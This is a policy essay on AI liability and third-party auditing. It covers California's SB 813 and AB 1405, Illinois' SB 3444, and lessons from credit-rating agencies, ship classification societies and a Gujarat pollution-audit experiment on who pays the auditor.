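California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, an AI governance organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have protected anyone sued over a certified model from claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become certifiers.

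The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. A business using certified AI would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make its conduct seem intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients.

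Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. By July 2026 the bill no longer included a liability shield and instead proposed a state commission to write safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have expertise in every industry. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September includes neither the commission nor the shield.

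The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The law does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law lacks two of the features Hadfield and Clark consider essential, outcomes set by the government and a duty to buy the service, though the Office of Sen. McNerney calls it a landmark.

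AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether an AI system's controls meet California law must first join a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have kept them from working there for 12 months afterwards. The auditor must give its report to the company, but the company does not have to publish it. The register will also have little effect until other laws require audits. As of July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no California law that required AI audits, because legislators had removed the requirement from several bills, including SB 53.

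The history of SB 813 only partly fits the capture theory. In 2025 the trade group TechNet complained that industry might have too little say, and the enacted law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. But TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even when it offered developers near-total immunity, and that immunity was later removed.

### Who pays the checker

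Credit-rating agencies show how private oversight can fail. They judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and since the 1970s their fees have come mostly from bond sellers. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. More competition does not necessarily help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Han Xia found in 2014 that the quality of Standard & Poor's ratings improved after an agency paid by investors began covering the same companies. Both studies are observational, but together they suggest that who pays a rating agency affects the quality of ratings.

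Shipping has a similar arrangement. Shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships, and many governments rely on the societies' certificates. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the Italian society that had certified it. Critics had long accused owners of moving to another society when the first demanded repairs. The leading societies now require an owner to deal with overdue repairs before a new society takes over the ship. Hadfield and Clark's scheme could use the same rule. They want switching to be easy so that regulators compete on cost, but this also lets a developer leave a regulator that has found a problem.

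The best evidence on payment rules comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when about 59 per cent did. The researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants:

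- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment introduced random assignment, the central fund and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned pollution, which an inspector can measure with an instrument. Others can repeat a test of an AI model too, perhaps more easily than a smokestack reading, but if the test is bad, repeating it honestly will miss the same danger.

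| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Payment | What a good result earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer buys from a licensed regulator | Compliance with the law |
| Ball | No | Certifiers compete on cost, among other things | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, as introduced | No | Certifiers may earn fees | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
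| SB 813, as enacted | No | The company may pay, but not according to the result | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| AB 1405 | Only if another law requires an audit | Reasonable fees allowed | A report to the company |
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Fixed fee from a central pool, auditor assigned at random | An accurate record with the regulator |

California's ban on fees that depend on the result stops the crudest form of bribery. But an auditor that earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years could still lose $10 million by reporting bad findings. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic goes further on this point than either California law by suggesting government or pooled funding for evaluators. However, whoever runs the pool could favour or underfund particular evaluators.

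### The lobbying over liability in Illinois

Developers also lobby over their liability for harm. Illinois' SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic was lobbying against it.

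The protection would have begun at the scale of harm where the judgment-proof problem becomes serious. A merely careless developer could have owed damages for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $2 billion one. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill required only the company's own reports in return, not an outside certificate. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, which is an argument for limiting liability, but a cap or an insurance pool would address that fear while still holding developers liable for carelessness.

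Anthropic would have enjoyed the same protection, so its opposition is hard to explain as a wish to avoid lawsuits, though it may have helped the company's reputation. Both companies supported Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

### Power that injures nobody in law

All these measures depend on someone being able to identify a harm. A court can make a developer pay for a poisoned city or a hacked hospital, but the law deliberately gives a business no claim against a competitor that wins customers fairly by serving them better. If an AI company took over most of a country's legal and accounting work by charging less, it would owe nothing to the firms that closed or the employees they dismissed. Buying most of the world's advanced chips or funding a winning candidate within the rules would also add to a company's power without giving anyone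 grounds to sue.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme could in principle reach further, because a government can require any outcome it can measure. One of their examples is a minimum level of consumer access to credit in banking, which concerns who benefits rather than accidents. A government could likewise require that developers and their competitors get computing power on equal terms. But it would first have to decide to limit dominance, and it could then do so through a law like those in the previous section, without a private regulator.

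Private regulators could also become powerful themselves. Three agencies issue about 95 per cent of the world's credit ratings, and a licensing scheme for AI might end up with as few regulators, each able to block a developer's products from release. A government would find it hard to revoke the licence of a regulator that half the industry relied on. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit the share of the market that any one regulator serves. This would keep the threat of revocation believable but require enough qualified regulators to cover the whole market.
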